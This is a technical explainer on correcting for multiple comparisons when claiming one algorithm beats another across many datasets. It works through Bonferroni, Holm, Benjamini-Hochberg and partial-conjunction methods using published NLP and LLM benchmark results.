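Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because the claim is the intersection of N claims and the null hypothesis is the union of N null hypotheses. The proof does not assume the tests are independent. This mattered to Berger because the industry's fabric standard covered nine properties, some of them probably correlated, and a realistic joint model of all nine would have been very hard to build.

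The chance of a false claim reaches α when A is exactly as good as B on one dataset and far better on all the others. If A and B are equally good on all of seven independent datasets, the chance is only 0.05⁷, less than one in a billion. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, cites a proposal to raise the significance level of each test in such cases to gain power. But a researcher doesn't know which case applies, and raising the level of each test to 0.10 raises the worst-case chance of a false claim to 10%.

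The drawback is low power. If A is better on all seven datasets and each independent test has a power of 0.8, all seven are significant with probability

0.8⁷ = 0.21.

If tests on 20 independent datasets each have 80% power, the probability that all 20 results are significant is about 1%. To have an 80% chance of significant results on all seven of seven datasets, a researcher needs 97% power on each. Wang and Owen note that the overall power falls as the number of datasets grows because the result depends on the largest p-value. Using a different test may not help. Berger used a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under somewhat stricter conditions, no other reasonable test has more power.

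If the researcher gets six stars out of seven, the claim "better on at least six" needs a correction, because without one it can be false up to 9.75% of the time. The researcher also cannot drop the seventh dataset and claim a win on "all six", because the proof requires a list of datasets fixed before the results are known.

### The argument for a correction

Most papers with a table of stars don't claim a win on every dataset. They report the wins they found, and the argument for correcting those has four premises:

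1. On a dataset where A is no better than B, the test still produces a star with probability α.
2. The researcher asserts every win that has a star.
3. This assertion is false if any one of the wins is false.
4. Readers rely on the assertion as a whole.

If all four hold, the researcher should limit the chance of at least one false win in the whole table. A 5% limit for each row is not enough.

If a single test is valid, its error rate follows mathematically. Researchers who write "significantly better on 8 of 12 datasets" are asserting every starred win. One false win makes a list of eight wins false, though someone might reasonably reply that a list with seven correct entries is still useful, and prefer to limit the false discovery rate instead.

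Much of the disagreement is about how readers use the table. A team deciding whether to replace B with A everywhere relies on all the rows. A team that needs a parser for Danish uses only the Danish row, so a false win on Turkish doesn't affect its decision. Tukey accepted separate error rates for decisions like the Danish team's. In his example, a doctor who suspects that a patient has diabetes acts on that patient's blood sugar, and the 19 other samples the technician measured at the same time are irrelevant.

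### The argument against

The best-known objection to corrections comes from epidemiology. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman (1990) argued that they reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) treats his paper as the clearest statement of the case against adjusting.

In the earlier example, A is better on 5 of 20 datasets and each test has a power of 0.8. Bonferroni's method lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which reduces the power to 0.37 if the measured differences are normally distributed.

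| | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false win | 54% | 4% |
| Expected false wins | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Expected missed differences | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Rothman is right that the correction increases the total number of errors here, from about 1.8 to 3.2. It prevents 0.7 false wins but causes 2.1 more missed differences, so it is worthwhile only if a false win does about three times as much harm as a missed difference. Dror and colleagues worry about false wins because they can lead people to adopt a complicated new algorithm that is no better than a simple old one. Someone looking for promising ideas may worry more about missing one. Corrections less strict than Bonferroni's miss fewer differences but can allow more false wins.

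Rothman also objects that corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. On this view, routine correction makes sense for random numbers but not for real data.

Frane, in a reply to Rothman and other critics, points out that Bonferroni's method limits the chance of a false positive even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. In the example above, A really is better on five datasets, and the method still cuts the chance of a false win from 54% to 4%.

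Frane also points out that Bonferroni's method gives a separate result for each test, in reply to a critic who compared corrected testing to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some results are abnormal. The critic's comparison would fairly describe a single overall test.

Rubin takes a middle position, in which the need for a correction depends on the form of the claim. Researchers need a correction if they would reject a joint null hypothesis because of any one significant result, but not if they require every result to be significant. According to Rubin, they also don't need one if they make a separate decision about each hypothesis, because each null hypothesis can then be wrongly rejected by only one test.

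Rubin's web page *multiple testing* gives the example of a study of whether men drink more than women, young people more than older people, and the English more than Italians. Few researchers would want to know whether at least one of these three statements is true. Rubin argues that the others need not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), Rubin adds that more tests raise the chance that at least one significant result is false, but not the chance that any particular one is. If we double the earlier example to 40 datasets, with A better on ten of them, the chance of at least one false win rises from 54% to 79%, but the false share of the expected wins stays at 16%. A starred win picked at random is therefore no more likely to be false in the larger table.

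One reply is that researchers seldom keep their claims separate. When they count the significance stars or write that A is better "across languages", they make a joint claim. By Rubin's own rule, a joint claim needs a correction if any single star could support it.

The other reply comes from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, whose view Rubin discusses and rejects. Mayo holds that the error rate should describe the researcher's whole procedure. Someone who tests 20 true null hypotheses and reports only the significant results will find at least one to report 64% of the time. Rubin answers that the 64% applies to a claim about all 20 hypotheses together, which the researcher never made.

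Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different readers. A reader who decided beforehand to look at the thirteenth hypothesis has a 5% chance of finding a false positive there. That 5% doesn't apply to a reader who hears about the hypothesis only because its result was significant. If all 20 null hypotheses are true, every result the second reader hears about is a false positive.

### Four stars out of twenty

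The earlier paper has stars on 4 of 20 datasets. If it discusses only those four, the weak claim that A is better on at least one dataset is safe enough, since luck alone rarely produces that many stars.

The four individual wins are less secure. Suppose that A is truly better on three datasets and certain to win on them. The table then has exactly four stars 37% of the time, and in those cases one of the four is false. If the false star is on a set of legal texts, the researcher may attribute a chance result to A's suitability for legal vocabulary.

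Rubin notes that the individual null hypotheses in a joint test are interchangeable, because a significant result on any of them is enough. One way to check whether the researcher can defend the lack of a correction by calling these four separate claims, then, is to ask whether they would have drawn the same conclusion if four other datasets had received the stars. If the conclusion is that A improves on B, they probably would have, and the claim needs a correction.

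The defence is stronger if the researcher uses each dataset to answer a separate question, for instance because the 20 datasets cover 20 languages with different users. But then the paper should also discuss the 16 datasets without stars, because the researcher asked questions about those too. Rubin concedes that leaving out null results can bias the wider conclusions, but denies that it changes the error rate of the tests.

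Rothman's position suggests treating the four wins as leads for further testing, which is reasonable if the paper presents them that way. The researcher can then collect new text of the same four kinds and test again. Because the four datasets are now fixed in advance, the claim "better on all four" needs no correction if A wins significantly on all of them. If A wins on only some of them and the researcher names those, the chance of at least one false win is at most 19%, compared with up to 64% in the original table.

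### Which tests to group together

Anyone who applies a correction must decide which tests it covers. With Bonferroni's method, a p-value of 0.02 is significant in a group of two tests but not in a group of three. A researcher who chooses the group after seeing the results can therefore choose one that keeps them significant. Three papers from 2026 use Holm's procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni's method, but they group their tests differently.

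In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared human reviewers with five AI systems that write peer reviews. They used papers from three machine-learning conferences and six scores, such as the share of serious flaws that a review catches. For each system and score, they ran one test per conference and corrected for those three tests, which gives 30 groups of three tests.

They write that a significant result therefore reflects a consistent ability and not an isolated success at one conference, but the correction only limits the chance of a false star among the three conferences. A real advantage at a single conference can still get a star. In 9 of the 30 groups, the difference is significant at only one or two conferences. For example, the system TreeReview scored significantly higher than the human reviews on novelty at only one of the three.

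A claim of consistency covers all three conferences, so it requires a significant result for each but no correction. Fifteen of the 30 groups have three significant results even with the correction.

Grouping by threes also leaves the risk for the whole paper high. If there were no real differences and the groups were independent, the chance of a false star somewhere in the 30 groups could be as high as 79%. Correcting all 90 tests as one group would lower this to 5%, but the smallest p-value would then have to be at most 0.0006 instead of 0.017. Groups of three are enough for a reader who wants to know about one system and one score, but not for someone who searches all 90 results for the most striking one.

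Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for more comparisons than the ones of interest. The aim was to use the published MMLU accuracies of nine language models to see which neighbours in the ranking really differ. Nine models form eight pairs of neighbours but 36 pairs in all. Chandrahas tested all 36 and corrected for all of them, arguing that a correction should cover every comparison performed, including those that nobody highlights.

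Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction, each with a p-value of 0.065. Their uncorrected p-values, calculated from the published accuracies, are about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would otherwise have been significant.

However, the size of the group did not affect this result. The three gaps have the largest p-values of the 36, and Holm's procedure applies the same thresholds to them in a group of 8 as in a group of 36, provided all the other tests are significant. With Bonferroni's method, the threshold would have been 0.0063 for 8 tests and 0.0014 for 36.

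*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of the programs they write, on two sets of programming problems. It uses several separate groups. One kind of group contains the three overall tests for a problem set, one for each measure. Another contains the 78 pairs of models on one measure, and another contains the four correlations in a single analysis.

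Rua and colleagues' main finding is that GPT-6 Astra is the only model that no other model beats significantly on any of the three measures. This draws on 468 tests, in six groups of 78 pairs. The correction sets a stricter threshold, which makes significant losses harder to detect. It is therefore easier for a model to remain unbeaten, but harder to show that only one model does. Putting all 468 tests into one group would make it easier still to remain unbeaten. Low power also makes it easier, and Rua and colleagues warn that the tests have little power on their smaller problem set, which has only ten problems.

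The word "only" depends on significant results, because each of the other 12 models must do significantly worse in at least one comparison. The correction does reduce the risk of error for that part of the claim.

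## Methods that limit false claims

To name the datasets on which A is better, a researcher needs stricter thresholds for the individual p-values. If the goal is only to say how many such datasets there are, the p-values can be combined instead, which sometimes gives a stronger result. Both approaches need only the N p-values, so one example can illustrate all the methods.

The example compares the parsers Mate (A) and Redshift (B) on seven genres of English. A parser identifies which other word each word in a sentence depends on, and its score is the percentage of words for which it does this correctly. Dror and colleagues calculated the p-values with a paired bootstrap. The last two columns give thresholds for two of the methods below, at a level of 0.05.

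| Genre | Mate's lead (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News magazines | 1.02 | 0.0046 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Newswire | 0.69 | 0.0376 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| Web text | 0.58 | 0.0823 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.88 | 0.0912 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| Pivot text (the Bible) | 0.42 | 0.0969 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| Broadcast conversations | 0.54 | 0.0979 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
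| Broadcast news | 0.36 | 0.1662 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Two p-values are at or below 0.05, so the significant-win count is 2.

### Naming datasets with Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures

Bonferroni's procedure has two steps:

1. Divide α by the number of datasets, N.
2. Declare A better on every dataset whose p-value is at or below α/N.

For seven datasets the threshold is 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and only news magazines pass. The procedure works because each dataset on which A is no better produces a false win with probability at most α/N. If A is truly better on k datasets, there are N − k chances for a false win, so the family-wise error rate is at most

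(N − k) × α/N.

This limit is never more than α, but it can be much less. If Mate were truly better on five of the seven genres, the limit would be two sevenths of 5%, or 1.4%, which is stricter than the researcher asked for.

Sture Holm published a procedure in 1979 that uses up some of this slack:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/N. If it is larger, stop and name no dataset.
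3. Otherwise name that dataset, and compare the next p-value with α/(N − 1), the one after that with α/(N − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Name neither that dataset nor any later one, even if a later p-value is below its own threshold.

For Mate and Redshift, the smallest p-value is 0.0046, on news magazines. This is below Holm's first threshold of 0.0071, so the difference on that dataset is significant. The next p-value, 0.0376, is above the second threshold of 0.0083, so the procedure stops and no other difference counts as significant.

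Holm's thresholds start at Bonferroni's and rise, so Holm's procedure selects every dataset that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. If six of the seven p-values had been 0.001 and the last 0.04, Bonferroni's procedure would have selected six datasets and Holm's all seven.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, proves that Holm's procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. Here is a version of the proof for datasets. Suppose that A is no better than B on z of the N datasets, where z is at least 1. On each of these z datasets, the p-value is at or below α/z with probability at most α/z. The chance that this happens on at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances:

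z × α/z = α

Now suppose that the procedure names at least one false win, and that the first one comes at step j. The j − 1 datasets before it are all true wins. Only N − z true wins exist, so j − 1 is at most N − z, which means that N − j + 1 is at least z. The threshold at step j is therefore

α/(N − j + 1) ≤ α/z.

Holm's procedure can name a false win only if at least one of the z datasets without a real win has a p-value at or below α/z, and the chance of that is at most α. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds for overlapping test sets and translated benchmarks, as long as each p-value is valid.

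Software usually prints adjusted p-values, which the researcher compares directly with α. For Holm's procedure, the program multiplies the smallest p-value by N, the next by N − 1, and so on. If a result is smaller than the one before it, the program raises it to match. The adjusted values for Mate and Redshift are 0.032 for news magazines, 0.226 for newswire and 0.41 for each of the other five genres. Raising values to match is also why three gaps in the MMLU ranking by Chandrahas all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

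### Tolerating a share of false names

The procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false wins among the wins declared:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i × α/N.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Name that dataset and every dataset with a smaller p-value.

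Unlike Holm's procedure, this one does not stop at the first p-value above its threshold. An exercise in Hemerik's text has the p-values 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720, with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The two smallest p-values are above their thresholds, but the third equals its threshold, so the procedure rejects the null hypotheses for all three. Holm's procedure rejects none, because 0.015 is above 0.01.

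The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can give many more significant results than Bonferroni's or Holm's when there are many tests. With 100 datasets, its threshold for the tenth smallest p-value is 0.005, ten times Bonferroni's. In Hemerik's analysis of property prices, with 279 p-values, it gave 58 significant results and Holm's gave 36.

For Mate and Redshift, the procedure finds a difference only in news magazines, as Holm's does. The result would be the same at a false discovery rate of 10%. At 12%, the procedure would find differences in six genres, because the sixth p-value, 0.0979, would be below its threshold of 0.1029. A researcher therefore has to choose the rate before seeing the results.

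The false discovery rate is at most α × (N − k)/N if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version allows any dependence by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 2.6 for seven datasets and 5.2 for 100.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure gives a weaker guarantee than Holm's. Holm's keeps the whole list of wins free of false ones in at least 95% of tables, while Benjamini and Hochberg's keeps the false share of the list to at most 5% on average over many tables. The share can be much higher in a particular table, but half or more of the list can be false in at most 10% of tables, because otherwise the average would exceed 5%.

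The guarantee also applies only to the complete list. Suppose the procedure finds wins on 40 of 100 datasets, and a reader cares only about the three in African languages. All three could be false wins, and if the other 37 were real, the share of false wins in the full list would still be only 7.5%.

Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, adding easy datasets also makes it easier to claim a difference on uncertain ones. Suppose a researcher has ten datasets with uncertain results. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 to be significant on its own. If the researcher adds ten datasets on which A is certain to win, the smallest uncertain p-value becomes the eleventh smallest of 20, and its threshold rises to 11 × 0.05/20, or 0.0275. Under Holm's procedure, the threshold stays at 0.005 because ten datasets remain after the ten certain wins. This is a good reason to prefer Holm's procedure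 when researchers choose their own benchmarks.

### Counting datasets without naming them

Benjamini and Ruth Heller described a method in 2008 that gives a corrected count, a lower bound on the number of datasets where A is better. For each u, it tests the partial conjunction null, the statement that A is better on fewer than u datasets:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and start with u = 1.
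2. Drop the u − 1 smallest p-values.
3. Combine the remaining N − u + 1 into a single p-value.
4. If the combined p-value is at or below α, raise u by one and repeat from step 2.
5. Stop when the test fails or u has reached N. The corrected count is the last u that passed, or zero if none did.

Dropping the smallest p-values prevents a few very strong results from being enough to support the whole claim. If A is better on fewer than u of the N datasets, then it is no better on at least N − u + 1 of them. A valid combined test of N − u + 1 such datasets would give a false alarm with probability at most α. The researcher doesn't know which datasets these are, but if their p-values are sorted, each is no larger than the p-value at the same rank among the N − u + 1 largest in the table. Wang and Owen show that a test using those largest p-values therefore can't give false alarms more often.

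These tests need no further correction, even though the researcher may run up to N of them. Heller (2011) gives a short proof in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*. If A is truly better on k datasets, the count can exceed k only if the test for u = k + 1 passes. The null hypothesis of that test is true, so the test passes with probability at most α. The tests for smaller u can't cause an overcount, and the researcher reaches those for larger u only after an overcount has happened.

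Dror and colleagues recommend two formulas for the combined p-value. Write p₍ᵤ₎ for the u-th smallest p-value.

Bonferroni: (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

Fisher: P(χ² ≥ −2 × [ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍N₎]), where χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom

The Bonferroni form is valid under any dependence between the tests. The Fisher form requires independent tests, and positive correlation can push its error rate far above α. If a form's assumptions hold, its count exceeds the true number with probability at most α.

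The chi-squared distribution appears because of what happens when A and B are equally good. The p-value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −2 ln p has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom of independent terms add up. The probability has a simple exact form. If q is the product of the m remaining p-values and s = −ln q, it is

q × (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(m − 1)/(m − 1)!).

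For u = 5, the researcher drops the four smallest p-values for Mate and Redshift and keeps 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. Their product is 0.00158, so s is 6.45 and

0.00158 × (1 + 6.45 + 20.82) = 0.045.

The full set of combined p-values is:

| u | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.412 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.196 | 0.083 |
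| 7 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

The Bonferroni count is 1 and the Fisher count is 5. At a level of 0.01, the plain count would be 1, the Bonferroni count 0 and the Fisher count 2.

The Bonferroni count always equals the number of datasets that Holm's procedure identifies, because Holm's condition can be rearranged as (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎ ≤ α. A researcher who uses the count can therefore also identify the datasets, with the same 5% limit on the chance of identifying any of them falsely.

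### How Fisher's count can exceed the plain one

Fisher's method uses every p-value, whereas the plain count leaves out any above 0.05, however close. If Mate were no better than Redshift on three independent genres, all three p-values would be at or below 0.1662 less than 0.5% of the time. Fisher's combined value for the three weakest genres is higher, at 0.045, because it also includes other combinations with an equally small product, such as one tiny p-value and two ordinary ones. A value of 0.045 is still low enough to conclude that Mate is better on at least one of these three genres.

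Every other group of three genres has p-values at least as small. So "at least five" means that at most two genres are exceptions. If there are two, the method doesn't show which of the 21 possible pairs they are.

In an even simpler case, two datasets each have a p-value of 0.08. The plain count is zero because neither result is significant on its own. Fisher's combined p-value is 0.039, which is evidence that A is better on at least one dataset, but the identical p-values don't indicate which.

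Dror and colleagues warn that naming the five genres with the smallest p-values gives no guarantee against false claims. In this table, the Bible text has the fifth-smallest p-value, at 0.0969, compared with 0.0979 for broadcast conversations. Dror and colleagues estimated each p-value from 100,000 random resamples, which leaves a standard error of about 0.0009, so running the same bootstrap again could easily reverse the order of these two genres.

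The corrected count also measures how widespread A's advantage is, and hardly reflects how strong the evidence is on any one dataset. Wang and Owen compare two sets of five p-values. The first has three values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then 0.049 and 0.8. The second has four values of 0.048, then 0.8. With Fisher's formula, the corrected count is 3 for both sets, although no result in the second set is much better than borderline. The Bonferroni count is also 3 for the first set, but 0 for the second. The difference between the two counts for the second set shows how much the Fisher count depends on the assumption of independence.

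### What the corrections cost

The next table shows how much power Bonferroni's procedure loses when the true lead is 2.49 standard errors. A single one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects this lead 80% of the time. The calculation assumes normally distributed differences.

| Datasets | Bonferroni threshold | Power on each dataset | Test items needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1.0 times as many |
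| 7 | 0.0071 | 51% | 1.8 times as many |
| 23 | 0.0022 | 36% | 2.2 times as many |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 21% | 2.8 times as many |

If A had this lead on all 23 datasets, uncorrected tests would find about 18 of the wins and Bonferroni's procedure about eight.

Holm's procedure recovers some of the lost power if A is better on many datasets. When A has this lead on each of seven independent datasets, Holm's procedure detects 64% of the wins on average, compared with 51% for Bonferroni's. If A is better on only one of the seven, the two procedures have almost the same power, because Holm's raises its thresholds only after detecting a win.

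With too few disputed items or resamples, some tests can't produce p-values small enough to pass the stricter thresholds. In the exact test for right-or-wrong answers, the smallest possible p-value with d disputed items is 1/2^d. A therefore needs at least five disputed items to pass the threshold for one dataset, eight for seven datasets and 11 for 100. A resampling test has a similar limit because, as Chandrahas notes, its p-values come in steps of 1/(R + 1), where R is the number of resamples. With 1,000 resamples the smallest is about 0.001, so no result could pass Bonferroni's threshold for 100 datasets. More resamples solve this problem, but only more data can restore the power in the table.

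### Choosing a subset after seeing the results

Researchers often become interested in a group of datasets only after seeing the results, for example when a parser seems to do well on all the conversational genres. Heller points out that the corrected count is valid for a subset chosen in advance, but may be too high for one chosen afterwards. The simplest example is picking the smallest p-value in the table and testing it as if it were the only one.

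Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, proposed a method that permits such choices. The researcher studies the data and picks any set of datasets, and the method returns a lower bound on the number of true wins in it. It works as follows:

1. For every possible group of datasets, use a combined test, such as Fisher's, of the statement that A is better on none of them.
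2. List the groups for which the test is not significant.
3. For the chosen set, find the largest number of its datasets that appear together in one of the listed groups. All of these might be false wins.
4. Subtract that number from the size of the set.

The bounds for all sets hold at the same time with probability at least 95%. One of the groups consists of exactly the datasets on which A is no better, and the test for this group is wrongly significant at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, the group is on the list and no bound is too high.

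Seven genres form 127 groups. For Mate and Redshift, Fisher's test is significant for all but 12 of them. The exceptions are each of the five weaker genres alone and seven of the pairs among those five, so the test is significant for every group that includes news magazines or newswire and for every group of three or more genres. If the genres are independent, Mate is therefore better on news magazines, on newswire and on at least three of the other five.

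This is more informative than either the count of 5 or the single dataset that Holm's procedure identifies. It also restores the newswire win, which Holm's procedure leaves out because it allows for any dependence among the tests. For the whole table, the method always gives the same number as the corrected count based on the same combined test.

However, a researcher can't try several combined tests and keep the most favourable result, such as the higher of the Bonferroni and Fisher counts. Heller warns that the bounds may lose their 95% guarantee if the researcher explores the data to choose the test. Heller suggests using a small part of the data, such as 100 of 500 subjects, to choose hypotheses and tests, and applying the method to the rest.

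The number of groups doubles with each added dataset and exceeds eight million with 23 datasets. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) applies the approach to problems that large or larger, and Hemerik describes a fast exact shortcut for a version based on Simes' test. Simes' test uses the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds and is valid under many kinds of positive dependence.

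Hemerik applied this version to 4,088 genes that might affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces. A procedure that limits the family-wise error rate identified 54 genes. The bounds showed that at least 104 genes were related to production, including at least 90 of the 100 with the smallest p-values. On a smaller set of property data, the bounds added nothing to the family-wise procedure's list.

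Fisher's test works poorly for identifying individual significant results in very large tables. To identify a result, the test must be significant for every group that contains it, including groups full of large p-values. Another *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) reports an analysis of 7,129 hypotheses in which this approach identified none, with a smallest adjusted p-value of 1.000.

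### Methods for dependent datasets

*Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) lists two further formulas for the combined p-value that tolerate some dependence. Simes' formula is valid under certain kinds of positive dependence. The Cauchy formula, which transforms each p-value and averages the results, is approximately valid under any correlation if each pair of test statistics is normally distributed. On the Mate and Redshift table, both formulas give a count of 1, so four of the five wins in Fisher's count depend on treating the genres as independent.

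Dey and colleagues also propose a method, e-Filter, for studies that share participants. In their example, five studies test the same 10,000 genetic variants, and the researcher wants to find the variants that have an effect in at least two studies. In simulations, e-Filter had nearly 20% more power than the Bonferroni form and kept the false discovery rate below its limit at every correlation they tried. Three methods that assume independence exceeded the limit at moderate and high correlations.

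Much of this gain comes from first screening out the thousands of variants that show no sign of an effect. A comparison of one pair of algorithms has nothing to screen out, but the method might help in a study that compares hundreds of algorithms with the same baseline.

Another approach estimates the dependence between tests from the data. The researcher repeatedly shuffles or resamples the items, recalculates every test each time and records the largest result. If the tests are strongly correlated, the largest of many chance results is not much larger than a typical one, so the threshold can be more lenient. In Hemerik's gene data, such a method identified 74 genes, compared with 53 for Holm's procedure. In NLP, this approach would suit datasets that share test items, because the researcher can resample the shared items together.

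### Software

R's built-in function p.adjust() implements the Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures, as well as the stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg for arbitrary dependence. The R package hommel calculates the bounds for subsets based on Simes' test. Dror and colleagues have published code for their corrected counts.

Chandrahas's evalci is one of two Python packages from 2026 for people who evaluate language models. It reads a table with one row for each model and test item. Its multi_compare function tests every pair of models, optionally on each benchmark separately, and applies Holm's or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the tests together. Chandrahas checked both corrections against an established statistics library. Another function calculates how many items a comparison needs for 80% power. The paper doesn't describe a corrected count of the datasets on which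 two models differ, so a user who wants the Bonferroni count has to add up the datasets where the difference is significant under Holm's procedure.

Arawjo designed the other package, evalstats, for evaluations of fewer than 100 items. Its main function, compare(), chooses a test and a family-wise correction automatically. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For confidence intervals it uses Šidák's correction, which replaces α/N with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). For seven tests, this raises the threshold only slightly, from 0.0071 to 0.0073.

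For p-values, evalstats uses one of two stepwise procedures. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if models 1 and 2 are equally good, and so are 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 must be as well. The Romano-Wolf procedure estimates the correlations between comparisons by resampling, and Arawjo recommends it only for 30 items or more. Arawjo considers Bonferroni's correction too strict for comparisons that share the same items.

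These defaults suit comparisons of several models or prompts on one set of items. With only two algorithms, Shaffer's procedure has no logical links between hypotheses to use, and datasets without common items have no shared sampling error for the resampling to detect. For two algorithms on many separate datasets, Holm's procedure in evalci or p.adjust() is simpler.

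## Published NLP comparisons recounted

Dror and colleagues recounted the wins in several published comparisons besides the one between Mate and Redshift. The programs date from 2017 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are no longer useful for choosing a program. They are still good worked examples because Dror and colleagues' paper prints every score and p-value.

In one comparison, correcting for multiple tests made no difference. Mate beat a weaker parser, SpaCy, on all seven genres of English, and the largest p-value was 0.0009, so the plain count, Holm's procedure and Fisher's count all gave 7. The methods disagree when the p-values are closer to the significance level.

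### Sentiment classification

The comparison of programs that classify product reviews tested a new program, AE-SCL-SR, against an established one, MSDA. The last column of the table is not in the paper and is explained below.

| Trained on → tested on | AE-SCL-SR's lead (points) | Published p-value | Holm threshold at 0.05 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen → DVDs | +4.90 | 0.000002 | 0.0042 | 0.000001 |
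| Electronics → DVDs | +3.50 | 0.0003 | 0.0045 | 0.0002 |
| Books → DVDs | +2.75 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 | 0.0006 |
| DVDs → electronics | +3.10 | 0.0011 | 0.0056 | 0.0006 |
| DVDs → kitchen | +2.85 | 0.0014 | 0.0063 | 0.0007 |
| Kitchen → books | +2.95 | 0.0038 | 0.0071 | 0.0019 |
| Books → electronics | +2.20 | 0.0119 | 0.0083 | 0.0060 |
| Kitchen → electronics | +1.60 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |
| DVDs → books | +1.25 | 0.0186 | 0.0125 | 0.0093 |
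| Books → kitchen | +1.25 | 0.0268 | 0.0167 | 0.0134 |
| Electronics → books | −0.70 | 0.4823 | 0.0250 | 0.76 |
| Electronics → kitchen | +0.05 | 0.9507 | 0.0500 | 0.48 |

Using the published p-values, 10 setups are significant when each is tested separately, and 6 remain significant after Holm's correction. Holm's procedure stops at books → electronics, where the p-value of 0.0119 is above the threshold of 0.0083, so that setup and the three with the next larger p-values are no longer significant.

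At a significance level of 0.01, the plain count is 6 and the corrected count is 2. The third-smallest p-value, 0.0011, is just above its threshold of 0.0010, so the procedure stops there and excludes the other four wins.

However, these p-values appear to be two-sided, although the paper's null hypothesis is that the new program is no better. In the last row, AE-SCL-SR got one more review right out of 2,000. A one-sided test in its favour would give a p-value of about 0.5, but a two-sided test would give nearly 1, which is close to the published 0.9507.

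The last column therefore shows half the p-value where AE-SCL-SR leads, and 1 minus half the p-value where MSDA leads. All ten wins now pass Holm's procedure, so the corrected count equals the plain count. (Bonferroni's procedure, with its fixed threshold of 0.0042, would still keep only six.) At the 0.01 level, the plain count falls to nine and the corrected count to five.

The published drop from 10 wins to 6 is partly due to the choice of test. If the test is one-sided, like the question, correcting for 12 datasets removes no wins at the 0.05 level.

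The approximate and exact versions of McNemar's test can differ on whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level, even on a large benchmark. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the language models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the two tests give p-values of 0.049 and 0.054, respectively.

### Word similarity

In this comparison, two collections of word representations, word2vec and GloVe, are used to score how similar pairs of words are, and each is evaluated by the rank correlation between its scores and human judgements. At the 0.05 level, the plain count over 12 datasets is 8 and the corrected count is 6, with MTurk-771 (p = 0.0425) and Verb-143 (p = 0.0431) dropping out. At the 0.01 level, the counts are 6 and 4, with SimLex-999 and MEN dropping out.

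One of the wins, on YP-130, is in the wrong direction, because GloVe has the higher correlation (0.53 against 0.50). The published p-value is still 0.0, and Dror and colleagues include the dataset in all four counts. Counting only word2vec's wins at the 0.05 level gives a plain count of 7 and a corrected count of 5. Neither count depends on whether the published p-values are one-sided or two-sided.

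The p-value for YP-130 is also hard to believe. The dataset has only 130 word pairs, and the two correlations differ by less than 0.03. For the p-value to round to zero, the scores from word2vec and GloVe would have to correlate with each other at about 0.995 or more. On WS-353-REL, which has about twice as many pairs and a difference four times as large, the published p-value is 0.21. Some values may be in the wrong rows, which a recount can't fix.

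### Part-of-speech tagging in 23 languages

Which method wins matters much more in the largest comparison, between MIMICK and Char→Tag. Both are used for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. MIMICK guesses representations of unfamiliar words from their spelling, while Char→Tag builds its representations directly from the letters. Dror and colleagues report a plain count of 11 languages, a Holm count of 6 and a Fisher count of 16. They say MIMICK outperforms Char→Tag in the six languages in the Holm count, which are Tamil, Hungarian, Basque, Indonesian, Chinese and Czech.

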